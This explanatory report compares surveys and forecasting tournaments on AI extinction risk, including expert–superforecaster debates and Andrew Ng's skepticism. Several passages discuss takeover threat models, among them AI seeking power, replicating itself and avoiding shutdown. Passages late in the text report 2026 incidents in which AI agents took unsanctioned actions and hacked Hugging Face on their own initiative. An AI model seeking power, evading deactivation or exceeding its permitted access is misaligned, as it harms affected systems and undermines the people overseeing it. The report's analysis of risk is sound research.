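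Answers within the AI Impacts survey follow the same pattern. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh, below authoritarian control and inequality, even though the survey's median estimate for an extinction-level outcome was 5% or 10%.

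The UCL researchers left probabilities out because they thought that asking experts to predict the chance of extinction hides the variety of their concerns and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In their view, a survey of researchers is useful for learning about the perceptions of people who steer the technology, but has little value as a prediction. That is a good argument for using an open question to learn what is on researchers' minds. But an open question is a poor way to learn whether they think AI could kill everyone, because they may have many reasons for not mentioning it. Asking directly for a probability has the opposite problem, because some people may give one without having thought about it before the survey.

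The result does bear on how much priority researchers give extinction risk. Someone who agreed with the 2023 extinction statement might be expected to mention extinction when asked what worries them most, but very few researchers did. This suggests that only a small minority of the field holds this view strongly, even if many more would agree with the statement if asked about it.

### Which steps of the argument researchers doubt

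The argument for loss of control has several steps, and AI Impacts asked about some of them separately. For one step, it asked 299 participants how likely it was that, once AI does the research, progress would feed on itself and technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years. Of these participants, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely.

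The median participant in 2023 thought superintelligence would probably come, but not suddenly. Assuming that machines reach human level at every task, they gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. A slower arrival would leave more time to notice and fix problems, which may help explain why estimates of the chance of disaster were fairly low.

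The step about unintended goals divided opinion more. Participants estimated how likely it was that at least some advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Only one trait, "take actions to attain power", had a median estimate below 50%. Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister on the list. However, 86% agreed that Stuart Russell's version of the goal problem, in which an AI system gives people exactly what they asked for instead of what they want, is at least moderately important. Some thought this problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI (31%), and about as many thought it was less valuable (30%).

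These answers came nearly three years before models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions against real systems, so researchers may well be less confident now that AI won't seek power. They could also be more willing to believe in a rapid acceleration. Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement and published the results in March 2026. Field (2026) later wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the job researchers at the top companies most worry about automating is "their own". Many researchers still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Interviews are a good way to learn why people hold a view, but the proportions among 25 selected people don't carry over to AI researchers as a whole.

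Some researchers doubt an earlier step, that present methods will lead to human-level AI. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. The survey predates all of today's frontier systems.

In the 2023 survey, 671 researchers answered a question about how far people's concerns about future risks from AI result from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of them chose "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A researcher can believe that most popular fears are confused and still put the real risk at 5%. But someone who believes both may not be eager to read the arguments of people who sound alarmed.

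### Concern and familiarity

Field's earlier survey, from 2025, suggests that many researchers have not read those arguments. He emailed it to 1,090 people with at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or an accepted paper, and about 10% responded. They fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Although 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would serve almost any goal. This idea is central to the loss-of-control argument.

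The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with concepts like this one. AI Impacts similarly found that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. People who worry about extinction often take such results as proof that skeptics simply haven't studied the question.

The worry could equally come first, since researchers who already find the danger believable have more reason to read about it. Some of the link in Field's survey also comes from his choice of sample. He set out to compare safety researchers with other AI researchers and engineers, and safety researchers learn these terms as part of their job. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. To separate them, someone would have to give the arguments to researchers who don't know them and measure whether their estimates change.

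The finding undermines the assumption that researchers who dismiss the risk have considered the case for it and found a flaw. Some certainly have, but four out of five respondents did not recognize a central term, so low estimates often reflect first impressions, as do some high ones.

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organizers of a gathering of AI safety leaders asked participants for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. That median is five times the figure from AI Impacts' first wording, although that wording set no deadline. The poll measures the beliefs of one community. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had told them to read memos by central figures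 in the group beforehand.

Self-selection can have the same effect when people volunteer rather than being invited. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined a set of forecasts made mostly by junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of the forecasters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, while 38% of respondents in the AI Impacts survey put it at 10% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the speakers began was 40–60%, on a question adapted from AI Impacts' first wording. The audience may have included few experts, but its answers show how strongly the topic attracts people who are already worried.

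### The 85% who did not answer

The AI Impacts surveys could also suffer from non-response bias. If worried researchers were keener to take part, the results exaggerate the field's concern, and with a response rate of 15% the bias could be large. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one researcher who had ignored her invitation said she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that those who do answer are more junior, or keen to have their voices heard.

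About 1,030 of the 18,459 people AI Impacts reached are known to give an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more. The true proportion of the group who hold that view could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of those who didn't answer share it, to 91%, if all of them do. Both extremes are implausible, but the answers alone can't rule them out. Under the milder assumption that those who didn't answer are half as likely to hold the view, the proportion would be about 22%, compared with 38% among those who answered.

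Grace and colleagues reply that they kept the invitation vague so that people could not decide to take part because of the topic. They also tested payment on a small group, found that it raised the response rate substantially, and then offered it to everyone, which should have brought in people with no strong interest in the subject. Only about 10% of participants had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, which suggests that few were activists. Most groups responded at similar rates, and more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

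The suspicion about junior researchers is partly right. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. But this hardly affected the result, because 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants. Experience made more difference, with the figure falling to 48% among people who had been in their field for twenty years or more. AI Impacts says that seniority had little effect, which is true of citations but slightly understates the effect of years of experience. Even if the whole field answered like this most experienced group, almost half would put the chance at 5% or more.

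These checks make a large bias unlikely, but AI Impacts could only compare people on characteristics it could observe. The checks would not detect whether researchers who find questions about the far future silly were less likely to respond than equally senior colleagues. A survey of a smaller random sample with a much higher response rate would settle the matter better than sending another 20,000 emails.

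### Who paid for the surveys

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts work, and both have supported efforts to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The UCL team also pointed out that the series comes from an organization focused on existential risk. This is reasonable to mention because the people who design a survey choose what to ask, and a participant who has just read a question about extinction will be more inclined to treat it as a serious possibility.

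Grace and colleagues disclose both funders, and their main defense against suspicions of spin is that anyone can check their work. They registered their analysis plan in advance and published the anonymized answers and the full questionnaire, so others can recalculate the results. The less alarming findings, such as the fall in the mean after 2022, are also public. But publishing the data doesn't correct any bias in the choice of questions.

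The people who ran the alternative surveys have views of their own. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the UCL researchers saying that the range of opinion among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". A team with this complaint has some reason to welcome the finding that only 3% name existential risk, just as AI Impacts has some reason to welcome a high number. The two teams' results are more convincing together because each team used a method that could have contradicted the other's results, and neither did.

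### Whether AI researchers are experts on this

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, expressed doubt in Scientific American that most people answering these surveys perform a careful risk analysis.

The survey itself contains good evidence for his doubt. One group of participants estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated the same for every occupation, and their answer was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that the participants had no settled model of the future.

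Some of their specific forecasts have also fared badly. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Less than two years after the survey, an OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are easier than research, but AI's mathematical ability was evidently not decades behind its ability to write fiction.

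Forecasters seem to do better over short periods. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in its more worried group was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research over the following year. This counts in favor of people who follow the field closely, and it shows that people alarmed about the long run can still forecast the next year accurately. It doesn't show that they are right about extinction, because nobody gets feedback on those forecasts.

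Grace and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say the participants are experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill, and they warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. But they argue that averages of many noisy guesses can be quite accurate in other fields, and that researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess because they know the technology. The argument about averages is the weaker of the two. Averaging cancels errors when people make them independently, but AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so they could easily all err in the same direction.

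AI researchers' familiarity with the technology helps them judge the early steps of the argument, such as how soon AI could automate research or whether training produces the goals that developers intend. It helps much less with the later steps, which concern conflict, institutions and human survival. It therefore makes sense to also ask people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, whose estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have been far lower.

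## Do experts and forecasters move closer when they argue at length?

Superforecasters earned the name by beating most others in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or two. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked them to debate the danger from AI with people who know the technology or study its risks. Both times the two sides argued for months and ended almost as far apart as they began.

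### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, estimated the chance of disaster from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks.

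Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Anyone who knew a decisive argument therefore had a reason to share it.

The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, which also includes disasters that humanity survives, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues add in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI.

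*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither experts nor forecasters had materially changed the other group's views.

### Accuracy and concern

One way to decide between the groups would be to check whose shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions.

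Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Experts had expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters had expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Across that question and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

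The experts seem to have done better on AI, but the superforecasters' caution about new technology served them better on some other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. Over all 38 questions, the two groups scored almost the same. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, which assume either that nothing changes or that current trends continue. Expecting little change is evidently a good habit for most questions, though it has led to poor forecasts about AI.

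The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This weakens both the argument for believing the superforecasters about extinction because they have the better record and the argument for believing the experts because AI advanced so fast. The test is limited because most of the 38 questions were not about AI. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

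### Eight weeks with better arguments

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the participants had not tried hard enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and that a few months of discussing it alongside a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb it. Rosenberg and colleagues designed a second project partly to test this.

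The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran through April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, recommended many of them.

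The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

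The participants were estimating the chance that AI causes an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this term much more narrowly than usual. Either everyone dies, or civilization collapses so badly that, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. The definition excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI.

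| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate explains little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in the field had just signed a public statement. Only one of the six clearly cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

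The question's wording does not explain the gap either. Skeptics often said that killing everyone would be very hard, so the organizers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was 1%, and the other group's was 32%.

### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Almost all the cruxes had to resolve by 2030. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants then forecast the most promising ones.

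A good crux has to matter if it happens and also has to have a reasonable chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in a measure called value of information. Write *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for the crux. The formula is

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

where D measures how far a probability has moved, from *p* to *q*:

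D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Using logarithms gives a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than measuring it in percentage points would, which matters when half the participants start near zero.

Their example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, these two changes score about 0.0080 and 0.0027, and their average, weighted by 35% and 65%, is 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so her crux scores about 2% of that. The best questions the concerned group found scored about the same.

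A related measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people's views would be once they knew the answer to a crux. A crux can score well for one person even if its answer would push the two further apart.

### The questions that mattered

The crux that would narrow the gap most was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that the best models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. If it happened, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

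Most of the expected narrowing, though, comes from the case where METR doesn't find these abilities. In a typical pair, the skeptic starts at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR finds the abilities, the concerned participant goes up to 30.5% while the skeptic hardly moves, so the gap widens. If it doesn't, the concerned participant drops to 19.4%. On average, weighted by how likely each result is, the gap of 22.7 percentage points shrinks by about one point, or 5%. No other question that resolves by 2030 did clearly better for so many pairs.

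For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates. If those researchers did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating such a change of mind as a sign of convincing new evidence, rather than simply following their friends. Even so, this means each side expects the other's authorities to be moved by bad reasons.

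The median member of either group would not change their estimate of catastrophe after learning about several popular topics, such as whether the US economy grows by 4% a year or whether the government requires tests before AI systems are released. Participants disagreed about whether faster growth would be a good or bad sign. When asked about a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy by 2070, ten said it would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it and four said neither. Some took such growth as proof that people can control very powerful AI, and others as proof that very powerful AI has arrived.

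The scores are rough. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe if AI caused two large and escalating disasters by 2030 was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. They also predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but shortly afterwards some of them lowered their estimates because of policy. People seem to be poor at predicting how their own views will change, which is a problem for any method that relies on asking them.

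### What has happened to the cruxes since

In one question, participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, in November 2026. The condition therefore appears to have been met, although a panel at Open Philanthropy formally decides whether the AI supplied the key pieces.

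The skeptics' forecast was closer on this question, with a median of 20% against the concerned group's 10%. Such a proof is a major achievement for AI, but in 2023 neither group thought it would much change their estimate of the risk that AI will kill everyone. If it happened, the median skeptic expected to put that risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, the same as each group's median at the end of the project.

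Another question, whose conditions have been partly met, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million to build after it sought power. In 2023 the median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. Hacking on the system's own initiative counts as seeking power, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 fits that description fairly well. But stopping a group of agents is not the same as disabling the model they run on, so the incident doesn't clearly satisfy the question.

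The attack is also relevant to the METR question but doesn't settle it, because the question requires agents to replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation together, and people did stop these agents. Among the five alignment researchers, Christiano warned in September 2026 of a 15% chance of irreversible loss of control within three years, and nothing in that warning suggests he is about to halve his estimate.

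### Why the two sides stayed apart

Low effort is the easiest explanation to test, and the evidence counts against it. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched the arguments the other group gave. Concerned participants knew that skeptics doubt long chains of events and think killing everyone is hard. Skeptics knew that the concerned group sees alignment as an unsolved technical problem and expects competition to make companies careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against low effort in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because people can summarize an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and the concerned group put in less than half as many hours as the skeptics.

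The organizers also picked participants because they disagreed strongly, and people at the extremes may be harder to persuade than those in the middle. That can't fully explain why they hardly changed their views, since the larger tournament did not select for disagreement in this way and its participants hardly changed theirs either.

If the crux scores are right, different expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement. But the scores may understate their role for two reasons. First, participants considered one event at a time, never several surprising events together. Second, someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect it to move much. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would soon be 1% or higher, their estimate today would already have to be above 0.1%. Skeptics' low scores are partly a result of this arithmetic, so it would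 be unfair to read them as stubbornness.

Different views of the long term explain more of the disagreement. The median skeptic put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

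Skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Some important tasks may still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Physical skill may lag behind mental skill. Society may also decide not to use the technology widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

The organizers then asked about a longer list of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

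| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Concerned, median | Skeptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows need not add up, because each median can come from a different person.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) cites the bottom row as a reason to think that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe. The row does show that many skeptics are not complacent, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". But the agreement depends on counting outcomes that people survive along with extinction. The median probability that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics, a six-hundredfold difference. A skeptic who expects centuries of warning also has much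 less reason to act now than someone who expects twenty years.

Distrust of long arguments seems to lie behind much of this. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other side was over the number of steps needed for extinction. They multiplied the probabilities of each step and got a small number. One concerned participant pointed out that her side did the same multiplication with everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying doesn't settle which list to start from, so the answer depends on what a person takes to be normal. Skeptics started from a world that usually changes slowly and in which humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived.

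One result supports this explanation better than the quotations do. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would find a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted. Such a solution would lower the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk to 2% but leave the median skeptic's at 0.1%. Skeptics responded much more to demonstrations, such as AI secretly swinging an election, than to theory of any kind, including theory that suggested AI would be safe.

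Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They argue that people who were carefully weighing evidence should have changed their forecasts, so it is more likely that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when nobody would live to see them proved wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other participants were, and made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. The overestimate is a real sign of bias. The forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI surpasses humans would show the same pattern.

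These explanations are compatible, and the data can't show how much each contributes. The strongest evidence is against low effort as an explanation, and there is fairly good evidence that the disagreement is about what happens once AI is very capable.

### Movement without debate

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, tracks how views change in response to events rather than argument. Every month it surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters, along with members of the public.

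In spring 2026 the panel again rated how important AI will be by 2040, as it had the previous summer, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who replied both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over nine months of news, the gap between them roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, although about three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point.

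On some questions about capabilities, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the superforecasters expected it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts did on the mathematical Olympiad. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about three and a half hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached three hours and six minutes within three weeks of the survey's opening.

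The panel's next survey, from May and June 2026, was about harm. Its respondents gave these median chances of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, depending on how fast AI advances by 2030:

| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. So much of the apparent disagreement about danger could be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity.

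Superforecasters no longer generally give lower estimates of AI risk than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters' median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. But neither that question nor the one about killing a tenth of humanity is about extinction, where the gap was widest in 2022 and 2023. The panel shows that events can bring the two groups closer on what AI will be able to do. In 2023, skeptics and concerned participants already agreed on much of that, but they still disagreed about extinction.

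### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

People who want a single expert number could try combining the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. If the concerned group (20%) and the skeptics (0.12%) count equally, the ordinary average is (20 + 0.12) ÷ 2, or about 10%.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues themselves used to combine two people's views on how likely a crux was. It works like this:

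1. Turn each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event doesn't happen. That gives 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 and 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988 = 0.0012.
2. Multiply the odds together and take the square root, which gives about 0.0173.
3. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173 = 1.7%.

The same two opinions therefore produce an "expert estimate" of 10% or 1.7%, depending on a technical choice that few headline readers would know about. The median of all 22 participants at the end of the project would be 2.2%, halfway between the highest estimate from a skeptic (2%) and the lowest from a concerned participant (2.4%).

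The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one group is right but has no idea which. It barely changes with how low the skeptics' estimate is, since 0.12% and 0.0001% both give about 10%. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are making noisy measurements of the same thing. It is much more sensitive to the skeptics' estimate, perhaps too sensitive, since one person who is very confident that the risk is low can bring it almost to zero. Replacing 0.12% with 0.0001% would cut the result from 1.7% to 0.05%.

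The combined estimate depends as much on the mix of participants as on the averaging method. If three-quarters of the participants had been concerned, the ordinary average would be 15% and the geometric mean about 6%. The organizers chose equal groups to balance the debate, and nobody knows what proportions would represent experts as a whole.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that a single probability is unsuitable when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die with a star on one side that you have seen, and three other sides that might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six, and a decision-maker who cares about stars needs to know both figures. Likewise, giving the risk from AI as "between 0.12% and 20%, depending on which group you trust" is less convenient than giving it as 10%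 or 1.7%, but the range reflects what the participants believed after eight weeks of trying to persuade each other.

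## How has Andrew Ng responded to extinction-risk claims?

In 2023 Andrew Ng sought out people who think AI could kill everyone and asked them how it would happen. He did this on his own, but it was roughly what skeptics did in a Forecasting Research Institute study that spring. Ng was not convinced, and he has since repeated his doubts to the US Senate, on television and in his newsletter.

Ng is one of the best-known teachers of machine learning. He helped start Google Brain, was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and co-founded the online course company Coursera. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he taught Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, at Stanford. Ng also has businesses that benefit when more people build with AI, including the training company DeepLearning.AI and AI Fund, which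 backs start-ups.

### From distance to mechanism

Ng's early objection was about timing. In 2015, while at Baidu, he said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded one day, but nobody lives there yet, so working on the problem now would be wasted effort. He repeated the point in a 2017 interview, TIME's *He Helped Create the ‘Google Brain.’*, complaining that people were neglecting real ethical issues to talk about things that "could be hundreds of years away".

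The Mars comparison holds only if dangerous AI is as far off as Ng assumed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which makes "hundreds of years" hard to defend. By then Ng was giving a different reason for doubt, which was that he could not see how AI would kill everyone.

In June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, Ng addressed the subject in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter. He said he respected signatories such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but struggled to see any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that AI brings other risks, including bias, lost jobs and concentrated power. He also recommended several critics of the extinction warnings, among them the investor Marc Andreessen,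 who argues that every new technology sets off a moral panic.

That history is a reason to be suspicious of alarm in general, although the warnings about brain fever did not, as far as anyone knows, come from elevator engineers. Ng himself pointed out that the current fears are different because they have "buy-in from prominent scientists".

Ng wrote that he thought highly of some of the people who disagreed with him, and so felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind". He promised to speak to a few people with a thoughtful perspective on the risk and to report what he found. Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’* reports that he similarly asked the public on Twitter to tell him why AI might or might not be a threat.

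### The talks with Hinton and Bengio

Ng spoke to Hinton within days and published part of the conversation. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, the two agreed that AI researchers need to reach a consensus on risks, as climate scientists have on global warming. Hinton's reason was that policymakers will ask researchers for technical advice, and if researchers hold very different opinions, anyone can pick the one that suits them.

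The agreement was that researchers should reach a consensus, without specifying what it should be. Hinton hoped they could at least agree on some of the main threats and how urgent those are, but three years later they still had not. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. A page on its website, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, names Ng as a prominent dissenter and treats the lack of consensus as a sign that the field is immature. The field may well be immature, but that doesn't show which side is wrong.

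Hinton and Ng chose to start with the question of whether chatbots understand what they are saying. Hinton argued that they do. A language model predicts the next word by turning words into sets of features and computing how those features interact, and he thinks this amounts to understanding rather than just counting which words appear together. He expected researchers to agree more about the risks once they shared a view of what AI systems understand.

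Ng took up the question later that summer in *Does AI Understand the World?* (Ng, 2023). He noted that there is no widely accepted scientific test for understanding, but concluded that there is evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. The two men thus ended up fairly close on the question they had picked, but their agreement did not visibly change Ng's view of extinction risk.

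In December, Ng cited the models' grasp of what people want as a reason to feel safe, arguing that a system that understands the world knows its users don't want to die. Hinton thinks such a system is also better able to outwit people. Answering whether AI understands the world is therefore unlikely to resolve their disagreement, since both expect the same answer but draw opposite conclusions from it.

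Ng also published a conversation with Bengio in which they agreed that a good next step would be to describe concrete scenarios where AI does serious harm. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* refers readers to his post on how rogue AI systems might arise and to a paper that classifies catastrophic scenarios in detail. Some of these scenarios would not answer Ng's question, because Bengio counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as a catastrophe even if most people survive it.

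### "It could happen"

Ng reported back on 25 October 2023, in the Halloween issue of The Batch (2023), DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. The people he had consulted worried about things like a bad actor who uses AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI system that wipes out humans inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species without noticing. In the letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he called these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and said they boil down to "it could happen". Set out in steps, his reasoning is:

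1. People should take a claim about extinction seriously only if someone can describe a realistic way for it to come about.
2. The people who believe the claim, when asked, offer only vague possibilities.
3. Nobody can prove that extinction won't happen, but nobody can prove that about most imaginable disasters either.
4. So there is no good reason to take the claim seriously.

The third premise is correct, and people who worry about AI sometimes argue as if it weren't. Ng's example is that he can't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and kill us. But the risk from AI is easier to study. Nobody has found aliens, whereas several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and researchers can already test the early steps of the argument for loss of control.

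The second premise is hard to check because in his letter Ng didn't name the people he spoke to or reproduce their arguments. His two examples leave out the argument that worries alignment researchers most, that an AI system with unintended goals would seek resources and avoid shutdown. That argument may be wrong, but it gives a reason to expect trouble, not just to consider it possible.

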